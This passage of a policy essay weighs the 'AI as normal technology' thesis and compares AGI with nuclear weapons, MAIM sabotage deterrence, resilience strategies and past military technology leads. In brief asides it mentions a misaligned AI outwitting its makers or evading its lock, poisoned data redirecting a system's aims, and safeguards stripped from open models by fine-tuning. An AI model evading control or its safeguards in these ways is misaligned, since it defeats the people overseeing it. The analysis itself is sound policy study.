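"AI as Normal Technology" calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails all at once, and a government that relied on it may have no other defenses ready. Restrictions would also leave the market to fewer companies. Many applications would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would expose every application that uses it. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s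 because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Resilience means limiting the harm from attacks and accidents, whatever their source, and recovering from them. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences. Governments can guard against biological weapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would help under either framing.

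"AI as Normal Technology" also calls for more competition and more open models, though it concedes that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Open release fits poorly with that advice, because nobody can recall a model that a million people have downloaded, whereas a government can repeal a licensing rule in a month. That is a good reason to release the most capable models later than the rest, even if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

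Alexander doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to shocks. He asks whether a state could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorist groups in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He adds that most serious proposals target the largest companies or involve treaties between countries, and would leave smaller open projects alone.

Delay and resilience can also work together. Suppose restrictions hold back a dangerous hacking model for six months, while hospitals and power companies need two years to secure their systems. The delay covers only a quarter of the time they need and is useless if nobody starts the work, but it could make a large difference to organisations that have started.

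### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic case for AI as a normal technology. American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he asked what would follow if the thesis were wrong. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw a 60 percent chance that by 2028 AI would reach recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which each model builds a better successor. Thompson thought the first country to reach it might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

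Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. According to them, Thompson thinks that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market. They answer that their claims about jobs and misuse rest on different arguments. Slow adoption protects workers because a company has to redesign its operations before it can replace many of them, but it doesn't protect anyone from a hacker, who has nothing to reorganise. The danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

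This distinction matters for national strategy, although they don't apply it there. It means that the argument from slow diffusion doesn't address hacking by states, which is the most plausible route from a short lead to a sudden military advantage.

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer about defence draws on the history of automated tools, which for years have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to the systems under test. The early internet was much less secure, and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another difficult period, in which schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies will be at real risk. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software, a step the two consider important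 but insufficient.

They judge how extraordinary a government measure is by asking three things:

- whether it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm
- whether it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm
- whether it bypasses ordinary lawmaking

Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls "modest" and consider voluntary testing before release much less restrictive than requiring licences for every powerful model. They worry that governments would keep adding restrictions as capabilities spread, and cite American attempts to limit encryption software. Courts and the executive eventually reversed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

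Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires more from government than nonproliferation does, which Thompson's side could hold against them. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of local institutions would have to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at this slower work, but they still prefer resilience because they think restrictions would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

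### How much depends on slow adoption

Alexander's broadest objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters. Hospitals buy a sepsis tool through committees and contracts, but 76 percent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. In a survey of lawyers, AI use rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures don't measure how much of the users' work changed, so they only partly address the point about working hours.

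His stronger claim is that the only adopters that matter at first are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. If they automated their own research, the resulting systems might help remove obstacles elsewhere. This argument is strongest for the laboratories, since armed forces also need new hardware.

Alexander also questions the limits. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so driverless cars may have taken two decades because their software learned inefficiently. Future systems might learn much faster. Other limits lie outside the software. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and a more intelligent system could shorten them only if society accepted different evidence.

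Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, who become more capable as their tools improve. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat the strongest programs for some years, but eventually the human partner added almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as one of relatively few tasks where speed is decisive, and they expected AI to gain no meaningful advantage over trained people in forecasting or persuasion.

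The thesis has become more conditional since 2025. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He expected recursive self-improvement to improve things that are easy to check, such as speed, but not creativity. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This partly fits his account, because proofs are easy to check. But he also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, which now looks wrong for mathematics.

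Parts of AI research are also easy to check, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. In their renamed newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 mounting evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods. Narayanan still expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI does every task that someone can specify. He makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, which could break human control, and considers it a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that such self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

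That exception changes the advice on strategy. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. But if a closed loop of self-improvement would be dangerous, governments need to know how close the laboratories are to one. *AGI is not a milestone* had already recommended early-warning systems for this purpose.

The claim that a few months' lead hardly matters depends on slow adoption. It remains reasonable for most of the economy, where companies still have to reorganise to use AI, but is doubtful for AI research and hacking, where a single organisation can put a new model to work within days. The case against relying on long-term secrecy doesn't depend on slow adoption, and the case for resilience gets stronger if AI spreads faster than expected.

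## Where AGI differs from nuclear weapons

Analysts have compared AI to at least fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the nuclear analogy now dominates the debate and is misdirecting AI policy. The analogy underlies calls for an AI Manhattan Project, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new form of mutual deterrence. Each proposal copies a policy that depended on particular properties of nuclear weapons, and it may fail or even do harm if AI lacks those properties.

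*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Much of their value did not depend on the two technologies being alike, because it is also useful to know why a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI.

### What the two have in common

Advanced AI models require specialised chips, much as bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider it fortunate for anyone who hopes to control both technologies that they share this need for finite physical inputs. When they wrote, the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Chip production is even more concentrated. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note in their AI Frontiers essay on nonproliferation that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced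 chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

AGI and nuclear weapons both need large facilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the leading data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that a country could not easily hide them underground. A rival can find them and, at least in principle, attack them.

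As with nuclear weapons, people fear that an enemy will get AGI first. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise whose participants debated how American security might suffer if China reached AGI before an American company did. Their views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last, which was much easier with the bomb.

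### No equivalent of a nuclear test

After the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear device in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Rehman recounts in the Modern War Institute essay that even then, some senior American officials would not believe their monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence. Rehman expects no such physical evidence of the first superintelligence. People might take time to agree that it existed, especially if it did not resemble human intelligence.

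AGI may have no sharp threshold to detect. Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of nuclear weapons as binary, because a state either has them or doesn't, and even a crude old bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They think the value of AI varies continuously with how well it performs, but allow that superintelligence might have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting first-mover advantage.

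An AI lead is much harder to measure than a nuclear one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, and historians can date its beginning and end. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the current American lead in AI at two to three months, while Pimpale's estimate was seven months. A president might accept very different risks to protect a seven-month lead than a two-month one. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to win could also rush ahead, with no test result to correct its mistake.

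The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, and the controls that followed relied on an unusual global consensus about the danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI's harms to a nuclear winter, with damage spreading in uncertain ways from one global system to another. If that is right, there may never be a single event that makes the need for controls obvious to all governments.

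### Uranium and chips

A supplier can sell a country a nuclear reactor without selling it a bomb. Light-water reactors can run on imported fuel, and a buyer that agrees not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium gives up the means of producing material for a weapon. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries, according to Klyman and Piliero. AI has no such dividing line, because the same model might help chemists find a new drug and help a terrorist make a nerve agent. An exporter that withholds the dangerous capability must also withhold much of the useful one.

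Chips are also a weaker point of control than fissile material. Horowitz and Kahn cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make substitutes. More fundamentally, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs, while no weapon design can produce a nuclear explosion without fissile material.

If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips would reach each level about 2.8 years after the leader, whereas a country with no fissile material would never build a bomb. A seventh is roughly China's position by the estimate in Foreign Affairs. China's actual lag seems to be months, probably because its companies copy American methods and because no American company uses all of the country's chips for one model. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can provide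 a window of time, so the important decision is how to use it.

The history of nuclear controls also suggests that countries will resist controls that preserve a rival's lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international organisation control of fissile material. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China would have similar reasons to reject a treaty that froze the present distribution of chips.

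### Copies and companies

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing them, so the owner may never find out, whereas the owner of a stolen warhead will probably notice that it is missing. Intelligence agencies can also watch for reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists crossing borders, but a file leaves much less evidence to find. According to Klyman and Piliero, by 2024 anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best and cheaply remove their safeguards by training them further on dangerous data.

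Cold War arms control relied on counting weapons. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, calls it a category error to apply that method to a general-purpose capability. A limit on warheads is meaningful because each additional one takes material and work, but a limit on copies of a model would mean little if the owner could make another in minutes. Counting chips would be more useful, though inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

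Governments also have less control over who builds the technology. The state isolated the Manhattan Project's scientists, whereas in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. Gibbons explores the consequences for command and control. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be released to the public, so the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, though indirectly, through others' misuse of the models.

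Gibbons therefore finds the analogy helpful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But Gibbons concludes that the American government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a crash programme would leave it with less of both.

Rehman adds that a government may not know what a company has built, which makes it hard to negotiate limits. In a crisis, a company might refuse to share its technology or provoke a foreign state by hacking it. Its staff and data centres are outside secure government sites, and the United States has not said whether its nuclear umbrella covers them. Rehman suggests publicly declaring some laboratories off limits to attack, so that a rival knows they are protected before it considers sabotage.

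### Constant use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Their value lies mostly in the threat to use them, so their owners lose little from a taboo against use. AI is valuable only when it is used. An attack on a data centre could therefore disrupt hospitals and banks along with a military project, and a ban on advanced AI would sacrifice benefits that a ban on nuclear weapons would not.

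Klyman and Piliero look for precedents in agreements that restrict behaviour instead of possession. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required American and Soviet ships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, but it didn't limit what ships either country could build. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. This precedent is not very encouraging, because Rehman reports that the United States and China have both run extensive cyberespionage campaigns to steal AI data and intellectual property. Rules of behaviour can remain relevant as technology changes, but they do little to prevent violations that are hard to detect.

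Millions of people discover faults in AI systems every day by using them, which helps make the systems safer, whereas nobody can practise a nuclear war to learn how it would go. Experience with current systems is less helpful for a much more capable system, or for one that behaves differently when it has more power.

### A system that acts

Even a nuclear doomsday machine would have been a simple device that did what its designers built it to do. Rehman observes that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Governments would also have to control an advanced AI system itself, because it might be misaligned and outwit its makers, a problem with no nuclear counterpart.

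The differences between AGI and nuclear weapons limit how far governments can copy nuclear safety technology. The United States shared permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an AI version that a country would want its competitors to have too. But unlike a warhead, an AGI might look for ways around its lock. Ding's research, which Hatz summarises, finds that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and much trust, since each side risked revealing secrets. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably be at least as complex, and sharing them might help a rival build one.

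Rehman also warns that an enemy could damage an AI system's safeguards by feeding it false data. Unlike a broken missile, an AI system that saboteurs have tampered with may keep working, but with different aims. This is a serious problem for any doctrine based on sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear doctrine to AI with a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. Waiting would be too risky for them, because a state with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone else. The prospect of sabotage should therefore deter leaders from making the bid. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*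 applies this to Washington, which might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to reach superintelligence first.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises and gives a rough probability for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
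- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If they do, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Attacks on a rival country's AI projects might begin with hacking a training run or hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. More extreme options are assassinating researchers, firing missiles at power stations and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across the country. Russia might also attack, and may have more reason to because it can't compete in AI.

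Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would restrain the United States. The same figures give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. That would be a direct conflict between two nuclear powers, with attacks on the territory of at least one, though not necessarily a nuclear war. Delaney therefore separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept the risk, while someone more worried about nuclear war might not.

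Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks before its rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

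MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set a Cold War precedent by limiting the superpowers' missile defences so that both stayed exposed to retaliation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Limiting security conflicts somewhat with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. A laboratory would need enough security to stop criminals but not enough to stop Chinese intelligence, and it could not be sure that a state that broke in would sabotage the model without stealing it.

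### Whether the threat would work

In an earlier paper criticising MAIM, Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These arguments concern different kinds of attack. Destroying a whole AI industry would be extremely difficult, but hackers might well delay one training run. The delay would have to last long enough for diplomacy or another attack to work, and the laboratory could recover sooner if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere.

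Another problem is knowing when to act. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of crossing a dangerous threshold in any given month. Intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real crossings but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other months. When they raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 percent

More than five in six alarms would be false. The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watched each other almost to the point of paranoia.

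Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, because states will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare cyberattacks whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. They recommend verification, such as chips that reveal their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This could help a great deal. If false alarms fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 65 percent. But inspections need the rival's consent, and it is unclear whether threats of sabotage would make the rival more willing to agree. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would, because states do not accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason.

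Critics also say that MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years. Delaney raises the opposite problem, that whoever is ahead could increase automation and computing power so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

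Recent experience supports Delaney's concern. The automation of coding at the leading companies is a substantial step towards recursion, and no government has publicly treated it as grounds for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. However, a grid failure is an obvious event even if the threshold for retaliation is vague, whereas a slow increase in automated research has neither a clear threshold nor an obvious event to mark it.

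They also suggest that a state could use minor sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far. Elsewhere they say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked. Anonymous sabotage may delay a project, but nobody can learn a rival's red lines from a data centre fire with no known cause. To send that signal, the attacker would have to reveal itself and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

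The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a determined state. Under mutual assured destruction, a country keeps its cities by not attacking, but Rehman and the other RAND critics point out that under MAIM, a country that stops building superintelligence loses its programme, which is about what it would lose to sabotage. If it has any chance of escaping sabotage, it might as well continue. Mazarr adds that a state which finished first could then prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose safer methods if its enemies threatened only the riskiest ones. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow and steer a race, but it is a much weaker claim than the analogy with nuclear deterrence suggests.

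The strongest argument for MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that the alternative may be unplanned attacks, since a frightened government might sabotage a rival even without a doctrine. In that case, agreed limits and regular communication would be an improvement. But the paper also calls for norms to change so that states regard a bid for superintelligence as a possible act of war and sabotage as self-defence. If governments are not yet inclined to attack, the new norms could create the risk of attack that they are meant to manage. Mazarr sees little sign that either the American or Chinese government now expects a sudden strategic defeat.

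### Riding out the transition

In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond, so its owner has less reason to fire first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter enemy forces that use AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the transition to AGI goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it.

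*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the proposal, lists the assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller consider too fragile to rely on together: that the United States will reach AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly and last, that rivals will not attack beforehand, and that society will cope with the disruption. The proposal would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous developments abroad.

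Rideout and MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could regard heavy protection as a drastic escalation. Both sides can cite the Cold War, when protecting missiles was stabilising because it ensured their owner could retaliate without helping it disarm the enemy. Protecting a data centre would also reduce the temptation to strike first, but the centre could keep producing more capable AI, which might eventually allow its owner to disarm the enemy. Protection is therefore stabilising if AI advances gradually and rivals can keep up, but alarming if one project might suddenly pull far ahead. The anonymous review suggests that Beijing might see American preparations as the start of a breakout.

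Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", is meant to reduce that fear by adding a formal promise not to attack a rival's AI. The United States would also keep up in AI development, gather better intelligence on other countries' programmes and prepare society for accidents and attacks. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for the promise to achieve much by itself. The approach also relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country faces a sudden choice between war and submission.

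The review calls Frelinger and Mueller inconsistent because they doubt that spies can tell when a rival is near AGI but still want an agency to detect dangerous uses of AI. The two tasks differ more than the review suggests, because an army has to build, test and deploy a new drone fleet, and other countries can observe much of that. The criticism is stronger for cyberweapons, which a state could develop and use with little warning.

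Fast self-improvement is the hardest case for Rideout. If a rival made a decade of military progress in a year, surviving the first attack would not be enough to keep up, and the review warns that riding out the transition might only postpone irrelevance. The United States would do better if it had its own advanced AI, which is why Mazarr includes continued investment. Unlike Rideout, MAIM offers a response to a sudden breakthrough, but only if the saboteur notices in time and can do lasting damage.

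Rideout would also cost more than new agencies. Companies would have to disperse data centres, duplicate equipment and divert engineers from improving their models, which may not be as cheap as supporters suggest, according to the review. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge, because a country that recovers better from ordinary AI accidents keeps more of AI's benefits. Backup power and better network security would help with those accidents even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

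## Historical comparisons between the atomic bomb and electricity

The steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer fall somewhere between the atomic bomb and electricity. They were useful throughout the economy and also helped to decide wars. Each gave its leading users a military advantage for a time, though the value of that advantage depended heavily on the opponent.

### Steam warships in China

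British engineers had used steam in mines and mills for more than a century before the First Opium War (1839–1842). The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that the East India Company sent to China in 1840, needed only about six feet of water and could go up rivers without waiting for the wind. By the end of the war, 14 of the 48 British warships on the coast were steamships. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, near the junction of the Grand Canal and the Yangzi, and the emperor agreed to negotiate because he feared losing control of southern China.

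In a review of Adrian Marshall's history of the *Nemesis*, the historian John Jennings attributes Britain's victory to its ships and also to its planning, which coordinated the navy, the army and the Company's forces against a disorganised defence.

China took about 25 years to build a steamship. Understanding Society's *Transmitting technology* (2010), which summarises research by the historian Hsien-Chun Wang, says that Chinese observers of the British ships saw a fire and turning wheels, and reported that the wheels moved "automatically". Commanders quickly copied the paddle wheels, which they could see, and had people or oxen turn them. At least one inventor, Ding Gongchen, understood the engine well enough to build a model locomotive 61 centimetres long. But a full-sized engine required precise metal parts, and China had neither the machine tools to make them nor a tradition of technical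 drawings to specify them. An arsenal at Anqing completed a 25-ton steamship in 1864. In a later book, Wang blames officials who did not realise how many institutions had to change, rather than general hostility to technology.

According to *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004), a Shanghai arsenal built a warship in 1872 with more guns and horsepower than the largest wooden warships Japan's leading dockyard produced in 1887–88. But European navies already had armoured ships and more efficient engines, and imported steel was too expensive for China to catch up. China lost naval wars to France in the 1880s and to Japan in the 1890s. Elman does not attribute these defeats to industry alone, because Japan's crews were better trained and China's southern fleet fought the French without help from the other fleets.

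### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's lead over Germany in battleships was much shorter, at less than three years. HMS *Dreadnought*, commissioned in December 1906, carried more heavy guns than any earlier battleship and used steam turbines, which Charles Parsons had first developed to generate electricity. The Royal Navy built it in about 14 months, partly by using guns and turrets intended for other ships. Other navies were already planning similar battleships, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*, but the first American ones were not complete until early 1910. Germany commissioned its first, the *Nassau*, in October 1909.

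The new design made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Sondhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this removed Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity to catch up. At the end of 1908, Britain had ten of the new capital ships built or under construction and Germany had nine, partly because the British government had cut its programme to two ships that year.

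Britain then recovered its lead by building more ships. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) counts 45 British and 26 German ships of the new types in service or under construction when war began. Admiral Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, had wanted two ships for every three British ones, or 30 in all. Britain had raised taxes to pay for its ships, but domestic politics made that difficult for Germany. Invention gave Britain a lead of a few years in one class of ship, but its shipyards and tax revenue kept it ahead until the war.

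### Military aircraft

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but aircraft became important in war only after 1914. From the summer of 1915, Germany's Fokker fighters had a gear that timed the machine gun to fire between the propeller blades. German pilots dominated parts of the Western Front for well under a year. In early 1916, the Allies ended this advantage by introducing fighters that did not need the gear, because the gun was above the propeller or the propeller was behind the pilot.

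In the summer of 1944 Germany introduced the Me 262, a jet fighter far faster than the best Allied propeller-driven fighters. It built about 1,400, but most never fought because Germany was short of fuel, trained pilots and durable engines. Britain's first jet fighter entered service the same summer. American factories produced about 96,000 military aircraft that year, compared with Germany's 40,000, and this difference in production mattered far more than the Me 262's better design.

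Air power was much more one-sided when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Italy had hundreds of aircraft and Ethiopia had about a dozen, few of which could fly. The Italians, who also used mustard gas, took the capital in seven months. Ethiopia had destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with the help of imported rifles, so a country without much industry can sometimes buy what it can't make. But an air force is much harder to import than rifles, because it also needs pilots, mechanics, spare parts and fuel.

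### Codebreaking machines

British codebreaking in the Second World War supports the superweapon framing best of these cases, because it gave one industrial power a lead over another that lasted for years. Polish mathematicians worked out how the German Enigma cipher machine operated in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. From 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park searched for Enigma settings with electromechanical machines called bombes. In 1944 they added Colossus, an early electronic computer, to attack a different cipher that the German high command used. Post Office engineers with experience in electronic telephone exchanges built Colossus.

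Britain's codebreaking advantage was fragile. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines, which multiplied the positions to search by 26, so a 20-minute search would now take nearly nine hours. Britain could not read most of the submarines' messages again until December, after sailors had recovered documents from a sinking submarine. For much of the war, German codebreakers also read a cipher that protected Allied convoys.

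Germany had the basic technology. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, but the government declined to fund an electronic successor. German commanders mostly continued to trust Enigma, so they saw no urgent need to replace it. If they had known how many of their messages Britain was reading, they could have changed their procedures within months. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and official historian, estimated that the intelligence shortened the war by at least two years. But the intelligence was useful only to forces strong enough to act on it. The British commander on Crete knew the German plan for the 1941 airborne invasion in considerable detail and still lost the island.

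### Synthetic nitrogen

Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia, a raw material for both fertiliser and explosives, from nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch and colleagues at the German company BASF tested thousands of catalysts and built reactors that could withstand very high pressure, and the first factory opened in 1913. When Britain's blockade cut off nitrates from Chile in 1914, synthetic nitrogen saved Germany from a shortage that might have ended its war effort early.

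Germany's lead in making synthetic ammonia lasted about a decade. The patents left out much of the practical knowledge, and an American plant that tried a version of the process in 1918 never worked properly. France obtained German expertise after the First World War, and a British plant began making ammonia in 1924. During the war, Germany's enemies could still ship nitrates from Chile, so they did not need the process to fight, and Germany lost despite its lead. The process had a larger effect on farming than on the war, since synthetic fertiliser now helps to feed about half the world's people.

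### The effect of the opponent

The table applies the four questions about the superweapon framing to each case.

| Case | Did it produce military power quickly? | Did the lead last? | Was the rival unable to respond? | Did the owner control the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam warships against China | Yes, within two years of the *Nemesis*'s arrival | About 25 years until China built a steamship | Yes, during that war | Yes |
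| HMS *Dreadnought* against Germany | One ship in 14 months, but a fleet took years | Less than three years | No, Germany built its own | Yes |
| Aircraft between industrial powers | No, it took over a decade | Usually months for a new design | No, rivals copied or found other solutions | Yes |
| British codebreaking against Germany | Yes, from 1940 | Until 1945, with a ten-month gap against submarines | No, but Germany did not know it needed to | Yes |
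| German synthetic nitrogen against the Allies | Yes, once the blockade began | About a decade | No, the Allies used Chilean nitrates | Yes |

A broad technological lead was decisive against a country without the industry to copy it, but much less so between industrial powers. This is clearest when the same technology was used against different opponents. Steamships overwhelmed China, but when France launched the armoured steamship *Gloire* in 1859, Britain launched the larger *Warrior* about a year later. Aircraft gave Italy command of the air over Ethiopia, while the powers of the First World War traded the advantage in the air every few months.

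The sides in these cases differed in more than steam and air power. Britain was also richer and better organised than Qing China, so some of the apparent effect of steam may be due to the conditions that allowed Britain to build steamships. Codebreaking only partly fits the pattern, because Britain protected its lead by hiding it from a rival that could have responded. The last column is not evidence that governments will control advanced AI, because none of these machines could pursue its own aims.

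### Whether AI could recreate the Opium War gap

Britain won the Opium War in three years, and China needed about 25 years to build one steamship. An AI lead would give a similar military advantage if its owner could turn it into military power long before the rival caught up. Current estimates suggest the American lead is too short for the most ambitious weapons. Pimpale estimated that the United States leads China by seven months and that building the forces for a disarming nuclear strike would take two to five years. Cyberattacks could be much faster, but they would probably not disable China's nuclear weapons.

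China today is in a very different position from the Qing empire. It has engineers, machine tools, AI laboratories and more factory workers than any other country, and it could use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack, whereas the Qing had no way to attack London. The equipment that prints the most advanced chips is its closest equivalent to the machine tools the Qing lacked. A shortage of one essential input can hold a country back for years, as a shortage of steel did in nineteenth-century China, even if its engineers understand the rest of the technology.

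The gap could still reappear if superintelligence invented devices as puzzling to rivals as the steam engine was to observers in 1840. Understanding Society describes a hypothetical case in which spies in 1950s Burma learn that American missiles navigate by measuring acceleration with very precise gyroscopes. This would not be enough to build a guidance system, which also requires a detailed map of how gravity varies around the Earth. Weapons designed by superintelligence might have many such requirements that no spy would think to look for.

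A rival with nearly equivalent AI could work them out quickly, so the size of the lead would be crucial. A gap between the United States and China like that of 1840 would probably require a sudden jump in AI.

The comparison better fits the gap between the leading AI powers and countries with few chips or engineers. Those countries could rent or download AI, much as Ethiopia imported rifles, but they might struggle to build and maintain the drones and sensors that would make it useful in a war. If they rented it, the supplier could also cut them off.

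### How an analogy selects policies

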